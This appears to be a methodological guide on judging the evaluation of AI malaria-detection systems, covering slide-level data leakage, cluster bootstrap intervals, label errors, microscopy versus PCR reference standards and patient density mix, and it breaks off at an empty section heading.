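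The team had also run a standard ablation study, removing or simplifying the parts of MalariaNet one at a time. One part analyses stain colour, for example, and another looks for parasites of different sizes. Under the random split, every part appeared to help, by 0.37 to 0.78 points. Under the slide-disjoint split, the differences ranged from −0.08 to +0.24, and the network did very slightly better without the stain-colour part. These differences were much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about one point.

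The most striking case was a variant with a different final layer, which Hou and colleagues trained on the Chittagong cells and tested on images of *P. vivax* from another laboratory. It scored 70.8%, against 63.8% for the original. In an earlier version of their paper, they presented this seven-point gain as evidence that the variant worked better at new sites. When they retrained both networks with a slide-disjoint split, the variant scored 55.0% and the original 53.2%, a gain of only 1.8 points. The standard deviation was about 5.5 points for each network, and the variant did worse than the original with one of the three seeds.

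No network had trained on the other laboratory's images, so they could not leak, and only the training had changed. A random split also puts images from the training slides in the validation set, so a developer who uses that set to decide when to stop training may keep a version that fits those slides too closely. The smaller variety of slides may matter too, as both networks did much worse on the other laboratory's images after training on 140 slides. Whatever the cause, a gain that depends on how the developers divided their training images is not good evidence for a new final layer.

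### Thirty slides instead of 4,000 cells

Leakage also makes accuracy figures look more precise than they are. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval treats every test cell as independent evidence. It gives about ±0.6 points for Hou and colleagues' slide-disjoint test sets, which had between 3,320 and 4,719 cells. But the network may get many cells wrong at once on a badly stained slide, so 100 cells from one slide carry less information than 100 cells from 100 slides.

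To allow for this, the researchers resampled whole slides, a method called a cluster bootstrap. They drew 30 slides at random from the 30 in the test set, with repeats allowed, and calculated the accuracy on that draw. They did this 20,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval, which was ±1.2 points for two of the seeds and ±3.3 for the third.

Statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect:

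design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the average number of cells per slide and ρ is the correlation between the results for two cells from the same slide. Dividing the number of cells by the design effect gives the number of independent cells that would be equally informative. Hou and colleagues found design effects of 4 to 27. With about 110 cells per slide, a correlation of only 0.03 produces a design effect of about 4, which roughly doubles the width of the interval. With a design effect of 27, a test set of 4,719 cells is only as informative as about 175 independent cells.

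MalariaNet scored 96.66%, 95.95% and 94.24% on the three draws of slides. Two papers that use slide-disjoint splits can therefore differ by two points just because one had easier slides. Kunwar and Dangol conclude that their network is better than MalariaNet because it scored 97.96% on one draw of 40 slides, compared with MalariaNet's 95.6%. Their network may be better, but this comparison isn't enough to show that. Their final version also scored only 0.02 points higher than their own baseline, a difference of one cell out of 5,237.

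Some of the same researchers later showed in *PathoSafe* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) how clustering can reverse a conclusion. They kept slides apart throughout and gave MalariaNet a small add-on that refers unfamiliar images to a specialist. They also blurred and discoloured some cell images, trained another program to repair them and calculated an upper limit on the error rate after repair, which was meant to hold with 95% confidence. The calculation used about 3,600 cells from 30 slides. The limit was 5.4% when they treated the cells as independent and 25.2% when they treated each slide as one observation.

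He and colleagues then divided the slides 200 different ways to see how often each limit held. The cell-based limit held 40 times, and the slide-based limit held all 200 times. The error rate without repair was 23.9%, so the cell-based calculation appeared to prove that repair helped, while the slide-based one could not. The average error after repair was only about 6%, so the program probably did help, and the researchers estimate that 38 independent slides would have been enough to prove it. All 200 divisions used the same small pool of slides, so the results do not show how well the limits would hold at another hospital.

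### Earlier measurements

Rajaraman and colleagues, who created the NIH image collection, measured how much leakage inflates results on it in 2018, although Hou and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had done so. Rajaraman and colleagues divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four. Their best network labelled 95.9% of cells correctly. They then repeated the test splitting by cell, as other teams had, so that they could compare results, and got 98.6%. This 2.7-point difference is larger than any that Hou and colleagues found. Sensitivity for infected cells rose from 94.7% to 98.1%. Hou and colleagues added a comparison across eight networks and evidence that leakage can create false improvements.

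A high accuracy figure does not prove that the same patients appeared in training and test. *Performance evaluation of deep neural ensembles toward malaria parasite detection* (Rajaraman, Jaeger and Antani, 2019) reports 99.5% for two networks combined, and also describes its cross-validation as patient-level. But that result is hard to reconcile with the 95% to 97% that other teams get on unfamiliar slides. The accuracy also varied by only 0.1 points between the five groups, about what you would expect if every cell were independent, whereas the best networks of 2018 varied by 0.8 or 0.9. A list of the patients in each group would help readers judge the 99.5%.

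Al Kafi, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EMFE*, estimate that leakage inflated accuracy in earlier studies by 3 to 19 percentage points. The lower figure is rounded from the 2.7 points in Rajaraman and colleagues' study. The upper one comes from a study whose accuracy was 96.9% for cells and 78.0% for patients, and that gap may come more from the difficulty of diagnosing a patient from thousands of cells than from how the researchers split the data. The two are easy to confuse because "patient-level" can mean either splitting the data by patient or diagnosing each patient.

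In the direct comparisons, leakage adds between a quarter of a point and three points to cell-level accuracy on these images. That explains little of the gap between 95% accuracy on test cells and the 74.1% of patients whom Malaria Screener diagnosed correctly in Sudan. A developer could fairly say that a random split gives nearly the right accuracy and keeps the results comparable with older papers. Even when the slides are separated, cell-level accuracy doesn't show how well a system diagnoses patients. Al Kafi and colleagues kept training and test patients separate and labelled 94.6% of cells correctly, with an interval of 93.6% to 95.7%. But when they turned the cell results into diagnoses in the simplest way, only 14% of the healthy people tested negative. A higher threshold cleared all the healthy people but lowered sensitivity by 12.7 points, mostly among patients with few parasites.

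The measured effect is small partly because all 200 slides came from one hospital. Slides held out of training still had much the same stain and equipment as the training slides, so testing on them is fairly easy. MalariaNet's accuracy was 79.5% on *P. falciparum* images from a European laboratory.

### Why pooling collections is not external validation

Some developers try to make a test more demanding by combining several public image collections and splitting the mixture at random. This gives the network more varied training, which is useful, but the test then contains cells from every laboratory that supplied training images, so it measures performance only at those laboratories. External validation requires images from a laboratory that contributed nothing to training.

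Pooling datasets can create new shortcuts. According to the National Library of Medicine (NLM), its thin-film photographs of *P. vivax* come from Bangkok and those of *P. falciparum* come from Chittagong. The two sets also differ in size and file format; NLM's *Malaria Data* page lists TIFF files for the first and JPEG files for the second. A network trained on both sets to tell the species apart might instead learn to tell Bangkok images from Chittagong images. Keeping each patient on one side of the split would not reveal this, because the city would still match the species in the test set. Only test images from a laboratory that supplied both species would reveal it.

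Collections may also overlap. NLM lists the 27,558 single-cell images alongside whole photographs from 193 people at the same Chittagong hospital. A developer who cut cells from those photographs and added them to the single-cell images could well include the same patients, or even the same cells, twice. Developers can avoid most of these problems by training on all the collections but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each collection. They should report each result separately, since an average can hide a laboratory where the system fails.

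### How to split by slide

For the NIH images, a slide-disjoint split takes only a few extra lines of code. The developer starts from NLM's own files, whose names identify the slide, as in C33P1thinF_IMG_20150619_114756a_cell_179.png. Hou and colleagues grouped all the images by the number after the first C, here 33, which gave exactly 200 groups. The longer code, C33P1, was readable in only 86.5% of the names. NLM also provides files that match each cell to a patient. Al Kafi and colleagues found that these files agreed with the patient codes in the file names for all 27,558 images.

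NLM's list for the infected cells has 151 entries for 150 patients, because the team photographed one patient's slide on two microscopes. A developer who treats every entry as a separate person could put that patient in both the training and test sets.

The developer then assigns whole groups to training, validation and test, with a similar share of healthy people in each. Cross-validation by patient makes better use of 200 slides than a single split, since every slide is used for testing once. Al Kafi and colleagues cross-validated with 20 groups and held out another 40 patients for a separate test, on which their accuracy was 94.3%. Before training starts, the program should compare the slide identifiers across the sets and stop if any appears in more than one. Without this check, leakage is easy to miss because it produces good results and no error message.

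Developers should report how many slides and cells are in the test set, and calculate the confidence interval by resampling slides. To compare two networks, they should test both on the same slides, resample those slides and calculate an interval for the difference. Ideally, they would also repeat the split several times and report each result, as Hou and colleagues did, and publish the list of slides in each set so that other teams can use the same split.

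"Stratified" only means that the training and test sets have the same proportion of infected cells, so the same patients may still appear in both. *CT-Malaria Detection via Adaptive-Weighted Deep Learning Models* mentions "patient-level de-duplication when feasible", which leaves open whether it was feasible. If a paper on the NIH images does not mention patients or slides when describing the split, the safest assumption is that the researchers divided the cells at random.

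## Check who supplied the right answers and how far they agree

A slide-disjoint split puts new patients in the test set, but the score still depends on who decided which of them were infected. For cell images, one expert usually marked the parasites on a screen. For patients, the answers may come from one microscopist, two microscopists with a third to settle disagreements, a large panel, or PCR. Mistakes in these answers can lower a system's score, but they raise it when the system makes the same mistakes.

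### Errors in the cell labels

A single slide reader in Bangkok labelled all 27,558 cells in the NIH collection, and other teams have since found errors in the labels. Fuhad, Tuba and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Based Automatic Malaria Parasite Detection from Blood Smear*, noticed that some cells labelled infected looked healthy, and the reverse, and asked an expert to check them. They then set aside 647 "infected" and 750 "uninfected" cells as wrong or suspicious, about 5% of the collection, and reported 99.23% accuracy on the rest.

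If all 1,397 suspicious labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would score only 94.9% on the original collection. Some networks score higher than that even on patients left out of training, so either many of those labels were right or the networks had learned the annotator's habits. Fuhad and colleagues' cleaning corrects real errors, but it also removes cells that even an expert finds doubtful, which makes the test easier. Their score of 99.23% is therefore not comparable with scores on the full collection.

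Rechecking only the cells a network appears to get wrong is less reliable. The best network in *Improving Malaria Parasite Detection from Red Blood Cell* (2019) got 63 of 2,756 NIH test cells wrong. With a pathologist's help, the researchers concluded that 38% of its false positives were infected cells with the wrong label. Even if all 63 errors were false positives, correcting those labels would raise accuracy only from 97.7% to 98.6%. Such a check can hardly lower a score, because nobody rechecks the cells where the network and the label agree, and some of those labels may also be wrong. A fairer check is for an expert to re-read a random sample of all the test cells without seeing the labels or the network's answers.

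Missing labels can also distort accuracy scores. Wilm, Rivera Monroy and colleagues (2025), in *A COCO-Formatted Instance-Level Dataset for Plasmodium Falciparum Detection*, worked with whole photographs from the same Bangladeshi hospital. A cell-finding program found 19,592 unlabelled cells, about 10% of the cells in 800 photographs. Most lay at the edges of the picture, where the annotator may have overlooked them or skipped them because partly visible cells are hard to judge. If software correctly found a parasite in one of these cells, the result would count as a false alarm, so Wilm and colleagues recommend leaving them out of evaluations. They also trained a network on a smaller set of photographs in which the edge cells often lacked labels. It missed 81.8% of the unlabelled cells in the larger set, so it had probably learned to ignore the edges as the annotator did.

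Some researchers let annotators mark a cell as doubtful, and must then decide how to score it. *Malaria Detection Using Advanced Deep Learning Architecture* counted cells marked "difficult" as infected, so that the system would flag anything suspicious for a specialist. That makes sense for screening, but a network that correctly classified a difficult cell as healthy would be marked wrong.

Whether using more annotators helps depends on how they work. For *Automated detection and staging of malaria parasites from cytological smears*, ten experts in two laboratories labelled images of cultured parasites over five rounds, each time correcting labels proposed by the current version of the software. This saves a lot of time, but people tend to accept plausible suggestions. If a team labels its test images this way, the labels will be biased towards the software's answers.

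### Disagreement about patients

Expert microscopists also often disagree. All the microscopists in the Sudanese app study held WHO level 1 certificates, but Yu and colleagues report that the first two readings agreed on species and parasite density for only 27 of the 100 patients with positive slides.

The readers may still have agreed on whether the other 73 patients had malaria, because researchers usually call two readings discordant if the counts differ by more than a set amount. In *High prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum gametocyte infections in school-age children*, a survey in Malawi, a slide went to a third reader if one count was more than twice the other and both were at least 20 parasites. For smaller counts, the limit was a tenfold difference. Yu and colleagues used the Obare method calculator, a spreadsheet that makes the same kind of comparison. But the Sudanese microscopists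 also missed some infections, as PCR found parasites in 11 patients they had called negative.

Routine microscopists do much worse on light infections. In *Performance Evaluation of Malaria Microscopists at Defense Health Facilities in Addis Ababa* (2016), Yitbarek, Nega and colleagues gave 60 laboratory workers 12 slides each. Malaria does not spread in Addis Ababa, so the workers seldom saw a case. They detected 65.7% of the positive slides. For light infections (140 and 440 p/µL), they detected 26.7% when an expert had stained the slide and 17.5% when they stained it themselves. They identified every negative slide correctly, but each worker saw only two.

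The study reports a kappa of 0.4. Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The workers agreed with the experts on 71% of the slides. Experts called 83% of the slides positive and the workers called 55% positive, so random answers in those proportions would have agreed 53% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, is therefore (0.71 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53), or about 0.4.

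*Malaria microscopy evaluation and quality assurance in rural clinics* (Schultz, Towett and colleagues, 2026) separates reading errors from film defects at 29 clinics in western Kenya. Clinic staff prepared two slides from each of 1,494 patients. They stained and read one as usual, and a research laboratory stained and read the other. Compared with the laboratory's reading, the clinics had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 92%. Their sensitivity depended heavily on parasite density.

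| Density on the laboratory's slide | Infected patients | Positive at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1–99 p/µL | 21 | 3 (14%) |
| 100–999 p/µL | 85 | 38 (45%) |
| 1,000–9,999 p/µL | 139 | 106 (76%) |
| 10,000 p/µL or more | 287 | 261 (91%) |

When experts re-read the clinics' own slides, they also missed more than 20% of the infections visible on the laboratory's slides, so much of the problem lay in the films. Eighteen of the clinics had recently run out of Giemsa stain for at least a week, and debris often hid parasites on a third of the slides. Even the 26 missed infections above 10,000 p/µL point to spoiled films or mixed-up slides, because a good thick film at that density shows about 20 parasites in every field.

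An AI system that reads a clinic's blood film can't find parasites that aren't visible on the film. If the reference standard is an expert's reading of the same film, these missed infections don't lower the system's measured accuracy, even though the patients go untreated. Researchers need a separately prepared film or PCR to count the missed infections.

Clinic records are also poor labels because the direction of their errors varies. In *Factors associated with malaria microscopy diagnostic performance following a pilot quality-assurance programme*, Kenyan clinics had called 204 of 756 slides positive, but experts found parasites on only 103, so at least 101 of the clinics' positives were wrong by the experts' reading. In *Mentorship on malaria microscopy diagnostic service in Ethiopia*, experts re-checked 750 slides and agreed with the clinics on 76%, with errors in both directions.

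Careful teams can be far more consistent. In a Burkina Faso study, *Accuracy of a rapid diagnostic test on the diagnosis of malaria infection*, microscopists re-read 300 slides without knowing the earlier results. Only two slides changed between positive and negative, and both had fewer than 50 parasites/µL.

### Disagreement about parasite counts

O'Meara, Barcus and colleagues (2006), in *Reader technique as a source of variability in determining malaria parasite density*, sent slides from 35 blood donations to 27 skilled microscopists in 13 countries. For each donation, each microscopist received a different slide and chose how to count the parasites. The standard deviation of the counts was typically 58% of their mean, and ranged from 30% to 250% across donations. Microscopists disagreed most about light infections.

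Part of the disagreement was due to chance. Two readers reported 80 and 0 p/µL for slides from one donation. A microscopist then searched both thick films completely and found 57 and 49 parasites, or 10 and 8 p/µL. A reader who counts 200 white cells examines only 0.025 µL of blood, so each parasite adds 40 p/µL to the estimate. At a true density of 10 p/µL, that reader will see no parasites about 78% of the time and otherwise report at least 40 p/µL.

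Differences in technique added to the disagreement. Readers counted anywhere from three to 8,600 white cells. For donations counted on both kinds of film, thin-film estimates averaged 30% above the overall mean and thick-film estimates 10% below it. Parasites wash off thick films during staining, and white cells are spread less evenly than parasites.

Correlations can also exaggerate how closely readers' counts agree. *Inter-rater Variability in Malaria Microscopy at the LEKMA Hospital, Ghana* reports correlations above 0.99 between groups of readers, yet one untrained reader's counts ranged from 0.15 to 8 times a trained reader's. *Inter-rater reliability of malaria parasite counts and comparison of methods* more usefully reports that 95% of thick-film counts by different readers fell between 54% and 184% of the group's average for the same sample.

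This makes a single expert's count a weak reference for an AI system. If a system always reported the true density and the expert's errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 58%, the system's count would fall within 25% of the expert's only about a third of the time. That rate corresponds to level 3 on the WHO scale for counting.

### The WHO slide bank

WHO's solution is to use many readers. *Performance of a fully‐automated system* (Horning, Delahunt and colleagues, 2021) describes how the slide bank in the Philippines that supplied its test set obtains its answers. The bank prepares about 200 slides from each patient, and 12 level 1 microscopists each read two of them. At least 70% of the readers must agree on the species, and PCR must confirm it. Each reader counts parasites against 500 white cells, and the median of the 24 counts becomes the reference density.

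Taking 24 counts greatly reduces the error. If the counts were independent, averaging them would cut a standard deviation of 58% to about 12%. The median would do nearly as well, and a single extreme count barely changes it.

The bank also never selects slides for the examination if readers' counts differed by a statistically significant amount. This is reasonable because candidates deserve questions with a known answer, and the test is still difficult because it includes infections of 80 to 200 p/µL. But a clinic also has to diagnose patients with ambiguous films. Suppose a system is right for 98% of patients whose films are clear and 60% of those whose films are ambiguous. If a fifth of patients have ambiguous films, the system is right for 90.4% overall, but it would score 98% on a test that excluded those films. Horning and colleagues warn that the WHO sets are generally of high quality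 and do not show how much slide preparation varies in the field.

### Two readers and a tie-breaker

Few field studies can assign 12 readers to each patient. They commonly use two independent readers and send any slides they disagree on to a third, a process called adjudication. In the eleven-country study of the EasyScan GO, Das and colleagues used the Obare calculator to decide which slides needed a third reading. A level 1 expert in Bangkok also re-read at least 20% of each site's slides.

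The rule for settling disagreements between readers affects the labels. Some studies let the third reader's answer stand, so a single expert decides every disputed case. In the Malawian survey, a slide counted as negative if any two of the three readers found no parasites. Readers who miss many light infections will often outvote a colleague who finds one. Under both rules, nobody checks the slides on which the first two readers agree, so if both miss an infection, the patient enters the study as uninfected.

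A level 1 certificate also allows more mistakes than readers may expect, since candidates need to get only 90% of the detection slides right. Dhorda, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *Towards harmonization of microscopy methods for malaria clinical research studies*, propose a stricter examination for research microscopists. It has 130 slides, 80 of them negative, and a level 1 reader may misread no more than 2.5% of the negative slides as positive.

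### How a system loses points for being right

If a study of 100 infected and 100 uninfected patients uses microscopy as the reference standard, and microscopy finds 90 of the infections with no false positives, the study will count 90 patients as infected and 110 as uninfected.

One AI system finds the same 90 infections and misses the same 10. It agrees with the microscopist on every patient, so it scores 100% for both sensitivity and specificity. Another system finds those 90 and eight of the 10 that the microscopist missed. The study counts the eight as false alarms, so the system's specificity is 102 out of 110, or 92.7%.

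| | Sensitivity against microscopy | Specificity against microscopy | True sensitivity | True specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the same 10 infections | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Finds eight of those 10 | 100% | 92.7% | 98% | 100% |

Using microscopy as the reference ranks the two systems in the wrong order. How much it lowers the second system's measured specificity depends on how many uninfected patients are in the study. With 900 of them instead of 100, specificity would appear to be 902 out of 910, or 99.1%. The system's positive predictive value would still appear to be 90 out of 98, or 92%, even though every positive result was correct.

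A system trained on a microscopist's labels is likely to make the same mistakes as the microscopist. When two people read the same blood film, its defects affect both readings. PCR has different weaknesses because it uses a separate blood sample and doesn't depend on the stain or on anyone's eyesight.

In the Sudanese test, Malaria Screener's sensitivity was lower when PCR replaced microscopy as the standard. Against microscopy, the app found all 40 *P. falciparum* infections among the 85 patients tested, a sensitivity of 100%. PCR found eight more infections among the 45 patients whom the microscopists had called negative, and the app had flagged only three of those eight. Its sensitivity against PCR was therefore 43 out of 48, or 89.6%. Its specificity fell only slightly, from 51.1% to 48.7%, because 19 of the 22 microscopy-negative patients it had flagged were also negative by PCR.

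### The miLab in Kumasi

A study of the miLab, the Korean thin-film device, shows the opposite effect. Addae, Awortwe-Quaicoe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of miLab™ for detection of malaria parasites*, enrolled 300 patients with suspected malaria at three health facilities in and around Kumasi, Ghana, between August 2024 and June 2025. A university laboratory tested every patient's blood with the miLab, microscopy and nested PCR, a form of PCR that copies the DNA in two rounds. Two routine microscopists read each slide, and a level 1 expert settled their disagreements. Staff using one method did not know the results of the others.

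PCR found *P. falciparum* in 104 patients. The table shows how each method did against it.

| Method | Infections found, of 104 | Sensitivity | False positives, of 196 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miLab | 98 | 94.2% | 2 | 99.0% |
| Adjudicated microscopy | 89 | 85.6% | 4 | 98.0% |
| Routine microscopist 1 | 91 | 87.5% | 0 | 100% |
| Routine microscopist 2 | 62 | 59.6% | 6 | 96.9% |

Adjudication did not improve on the better of the two routine readers. The two agreed on 61 positive patients, all of them infected according to PCR. Together they found 92 of the 104 infections. Both missed the other 12, and nobody gave those slides a third reading. The expert rejected three infections that one reader had found. In four other patients, the expert and microscopist 2 saw parasites but PCR detected none. PCR can miss infections too, so these may not all be the microscopists' mistakes.

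Addae and colleagues don't report the miLab's sensitivity and specificity against microscopy, but their figures allow an estimate. They give microscopy counts for all six infections that the miLab missed, so microscopy must have found those six, and the miLab must have found all 15 infections that microscopy missed. If adjudicated microscopy had been the reference standard, those 15 would have counted as false alarms, lowering the miLab's specificity from 99% to about 92%. Its sensitivity would have been about 90% instead of 94%.

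The miLab therefore looks better when judged against PCR instead of microscopy, and Malaria Screener looks worse. Microscopy missed infections in both studies. The miLab detected all of the missed infections in Kumasi, while Malaria Screener detected only three of eight in Sudan. A study that used only microscopy as its reference could not have shown this difference.

The miLab's advantage over microscopy is promising but not certain. The miLab alone found 15 infections and microscopy alone found six. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the two were equally sensitive. The six infections that the miLab missed included two that were not light, with 12,760 and 1,080 p/µL by microscopy. The study included no confirmed infections with other species.

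The device's parasite counts were much less convincing, averaging 3.7 times lower than the microscopists'. Addae and colleagues treated a difference of up to fourfold as clinically acceptable, a limit they took from a comparison of HIV tests, and 31 of 59 counts met it. WHO asks for counts within 25% of the reference. But the reference counts were also unreliable, because the two routine microscopists' counts were discordant for 43 of the 61 patients whom both had called positive. Nested PCR shows only whether parasite DNA is present, so it could not show whose counts were more accurate.

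### Infections that may not need treatment

The main objection to PCR as a reference standard is that it may be too sensitive. Nested PCR can detect infections below 5 p/µL, which neither a microscopist nor an AI system could be expected to find on a film. Where malaria is common, many people carry a few parasites without being ill, and a patient with 5 p/µL may have a fever from another cause. PCR may also detect DNA from an infection that drugs have just cleared. Yu and colleagues excluded anyone treated in the previous four weeks, but Addae and colleagues excluded only those treated in the previous 48 hours. On this view, a system that misses such infections does its patients little harm, and a low sensitivity against PCR is misleading.

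The objection is partly right, but researchers can meet it by reporting sensitivity at different parasite densities. *A digital microscope for the diagnosis of Plasmodium falciparum and Plasmodium vivax* reported this for the miLab, using 1,650 patients in Ethiopia and Ghana. The researchers used quantitative PCR, which estimates parasite density as well as detecting infection. For *P. falciparum*, the miLab's sensitivity was 94.3% above 200 parasites per microlitre (p/µL) and 83% above 20 p/µL. Clinicians who think the lightest infections are unimportant can use the higher figure, while malaria elimination programmes can use the lower one.

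The objection also applies to microscopy. Dhorda and colleagues distinguish finding parasites from diagnosing malarial disease, and a positive film doesn't prove that parasites caused the fever. An infection that looks light can still be harmful, because the mature forms of *P. falciparum* leave the circulating blood and a finger-prick sample can understate how many parasites the patient has.

Finally, the objection concerns sensitivity and has little bearing on specificity. Even if nobody wanted to treat the eight extra infections in the worked example, that would not mean the system mistakes healthy blood for infected blood. Developers also need to know whether a false alarm came from a speck of stain or a real parasite, because the two need different fixes.

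### What to report

Researchers should say who read the slides, what qualifications those readers had and whether they saw the AI system's answers. They should also say whether the readers examined the same film as the system or a separate one.

The researchers should then report how far the readers agreed before adjudication. A table comparing the two readers' positive and negative results is better than kappa alone, because kappa depends on the proportion of patients who are infected. For parasite density, the share of counts within 25% of each other is more useful than a correlation. The researchers should also give the rule for settling disagreements and the number of slides that went to a third reader. If they excluded ambiguous cells or slides, they should say how many and give the results with and without them.

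The best design compares both the AI system and expert microscopy with PCR, as *Diagnostic accuracy of an automated microscope solution (miLab™) in detecting malaria parasites* does for 190 patients in Sudan. This shows whether the system does better or worse than the method it would replace, which its sensitivity against PCR alone can't show. Researchers should also publish the number of patients with each of the eight possible combinations of results from the three methods, so that anyone can calculate the system's sensitivity and specificity against either expert microscopy or PCR.

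A team that can't afford PCR for everyone should test the patients on whom the AI system and microscopy disagree, plus a random sample of those whom both methods called negative. The team can use the sample to estimate how many infections both methods missed. Testing only the disagreements can overstate the system's sensitivity. In the worked example, PCR would confirm that all eight apparent false alarms were infections, and the system's specificity would rise to 100%. But its sensitivity would also appear to be 100%, because nobody would have tested the two infected patients whom both methods missed.

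## Check which patients were tested

Even when researchers check a system's results against PCR, its score depends on which patients they enrolled. Heavy infections are easier to find than light ones, so the same system can do well in one clinic and badly in another.

### Light and heavy infections

After their field study in Sudan, Yu and colleagues ran a newer algorithm, PlasmodiumVF-Net (PVF-Net), on the thick-film photographs they had collected. PVF-Net is designed to detect both *P. falciparum* and *P. vivax*. It detected 86.9% of the infections that expert microscopists had found, and its sensitivity rose steeply with parasite density.

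| Parasite density | Infected patients | Found by PVF-Net | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 p/µL | 8 | 4 | 50% (16–84%) |
| 1,000 to 10,000 p/µL | 40 | 31 | 77.5% (62–89%) |
| Above 10,000 p/µL | 51 | 51 | 100% (93–100%) |
| All | 99 | 86 | 86.9% (79–93%) |

More than half of the infected patients had over 10,000 p/µL, and the algorithm missed none of them. Suppose another clinic's infected patients were 40% below 1,000 p/µL, 40% in the middle band and 20% above it. The expected sensitivity would be

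0.4 × 50% + 0.4 × 77.5% + 0.2 × 100% = 71%

This estimate is rough because the 50% comes from only eight patients. If the true figure for light infections were at the low or high end of its interval, the total would be 57% or 85%.

Yu and colleagues' mix of parasite densities is not unusual for people ill enough to visit a clinic where malaria is common. At the 29 Kenyan clinics Schultz and colleagues studied, 20% of the infections were below 1,000 p/µL and 54% were at or above 10,000. PVF-Net would find about 84% of the infections in that mix. The lighter mix is more relevant to screening people who feel well, such as blood donors.

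Malaria Screener, the app in the original field study, had an even easier test. Only one of its 40 infected patients had fewer than 1,000 p/µL, and 23 had more than 10,000. The app found all 40. *Diagnostic accuracy of an automated microscope solution (miLab™) in detecting malaria parasites* describes 190 patients from the same two clinics, again with 100 positive and 90 negative by microscopy, who appear to be the same people. The lightest infection microscopists found among them had 351 p/µL, which is heavier than the 80 to 200 p/µL on the slides WHO's traditional examination uses to test detection. Delahunt and colleagues conclude that the WHO competence levels do not apply to results from heavier infections. Yu and colleagues nevertheless placed Malaria Screener at level 3 and PVF-Net at level 2.

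Accuracy, which determines the level, also depends on the share of patients who are infected. Malaria Screener detected all 40 infected patients among the 85 tested but correctly identified only 51.1% of the others as uninfected, so its accuracy was 74.1%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its accuracy would have been 56% (level 4) if a tenth of the patients had been infected, and 90% (level 1) if four-fifths had been.

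Human readers also have trouble detecting light infections. In *Performance of rapid diagnostic tests, microscopy, and qPCR*, a study of villagers in north-western Tanzania, microscopy found 40.4% of infections below 100 parasites per microlitre and over 99.6% of those above 10,000. An AI system's low sensitivity may therefore reflect the patients more than the software, and researchers can separate the two effects only by running another test on the same people.

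In *Correction*, Ewnetu, Badu and colleagues (2026) revised the results of their miLab study in Ethiopia and Ghana and reported them by country. They used quantitative PCR as the reference standard and excluded infections below 20 parasites/µL.

| *P. falciparum* infections found | Ethiopia | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| miLab, above 20 p/µL | 154 of 160 (96.3%) | 188 of 252 (74.6%) |
| miLab, above 200 p/µL | 145 of 148 (98.0%) | 169 of 185 (91.4%) |
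| Microscopy, above 20 p/µL | 125 of 160 (78.1%) | 163 of 252 (64.7%) |
| Rapid test, above 20 p/µL | 85 of 98 (86.7%) | 212 of 252 (84.1%) |

Subtracting the second row from the first shows that only 12 of the Ethiopian infections were between 20 and 200 p/µL, compared with 67 of the Ghanaian ones. The miLab found 9 of those 12 and 19 of those 67. With the Ethiopian mix of densities, the device would have found about 87% of the Ghanaian infections, so the difference in mix accounts for roughly 12 of the 22 percentage points between the countries. One possible cause of the rest is that in Ethiopia, where both species are common, Ewnetu and colleagues accepted a positive result for either species as correct.

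The miLab found more infections than microscopy in both countries, which is stronger evidence than its sensitivity in either country alone. It did better than the rapid test in Ethiopia but worse in Ghana. The comparison is imperfect because the two sites used different rapid tests, and the Ethiopian figure excludes patients whose parasites lacked the gene for the protein the test detects. Still, a health ministry that had only the Ethiopian results could easily buy the wrong test for a country like Ghana.

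### Species, age, severity and earlier treatment

Delahunt and colleagues expect *P. falciparum* to be harder to detect than other species at the same density, because its larger forms leave the circulating blood. But in Sudan, PVF-Net was slightly more sensitive to *P. falciparum* (88.5%) than to *P. vivax* (84.2%). The difference is two or three patients, and *P. vivax* infections usually have lower parasite densities, which may cancel out the advantage of its larger forms. Comparing species is therefore only informative within the same density band.

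Some systems can handle only one malaria species. Yu and colleagues left ten patients with *P. vivax* out of the Malaria Screener test because the app had been built for *P. falciparum*. In a clinic, nobody knows beforehand which patients have *P. vivax*. It caused 38 of the 100 infections that microscopists found at the two sites.

Patients infected with two species at once are also easy to overlook. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the miLab correctly identified only 5 of 18 mixed infections and mistook *P. ovale* and *P. malariae* for *P. vivax*. Experts miss them too. PCR found 18 mixed infections among the Sudanese miLab patients, and the expert microscopists reported none. Missing a mixed infection matters because *P. vivax* and *P. ovale* can lie dormant in the liver and cause another illness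 months later, and the usual treatment for *P. falciparum* does not kill the dormant forms.

The largest gap in the Sudanese studies is age. Both enrolled only patients aged five or over, and the median age in the miLab study was 29. Children under five account for 73% of malaria deaths, according to the WHO release that allAfrica distributed. A system could do better or worse in this group. Young children in places with a lot of malaria have little immunity and often have heavy infections, which are easy to detect. But they are also more often anaemic, which can make parasite counts inaccurate. The miLab estimates parasite density by multiplying the share of infected red cells by an assumed 5 million red cells per microlitre of blood. If a severely anaemic child had only 2 million, the device would report two and a half times the true density.

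Both research teams also excluded patients with severe disease. This is reasonable, because seeking consent from a very ill patient can delay treatment. But a wrong result is most dangerous for these patients, and a finger-prick sample can understate how many parasites they carry. A paper that excludes them supports using the system only for uncomplicated malaria.

Antimalarial drugs change how parasites look. Young *P. falciparum* parasites normally appear as a dark nucleus with a pale crescent beside it. Delahunt and colleagues explain that after treatment the crescent often disappears, leaving a round dark dot that closely resembles a common kind of speck on thick films. The Sudanese teams excluded anyone who had taken antimalarial drugs in the previous four weeks. Many patients buy these drugs from a shop before going to a clinic, so a system trained and tested only on untreated parasites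 could do worse in routine use. It would also be poorly suited to checking whether a treatment is working.

Addae and colleagues tested a broader group of patients in Kumasi, Ghana. They enrolled people of any age with fever and suspected malaria as they arrived, and accepted those who had taken antimalarial drugs more than 48 hours earlier. Their results are a better guide to accuracy in an ordinary Ghanaian clinic than the Sudanese figures are, at least for *P. falciparum*.

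### Choosing patients by a known result

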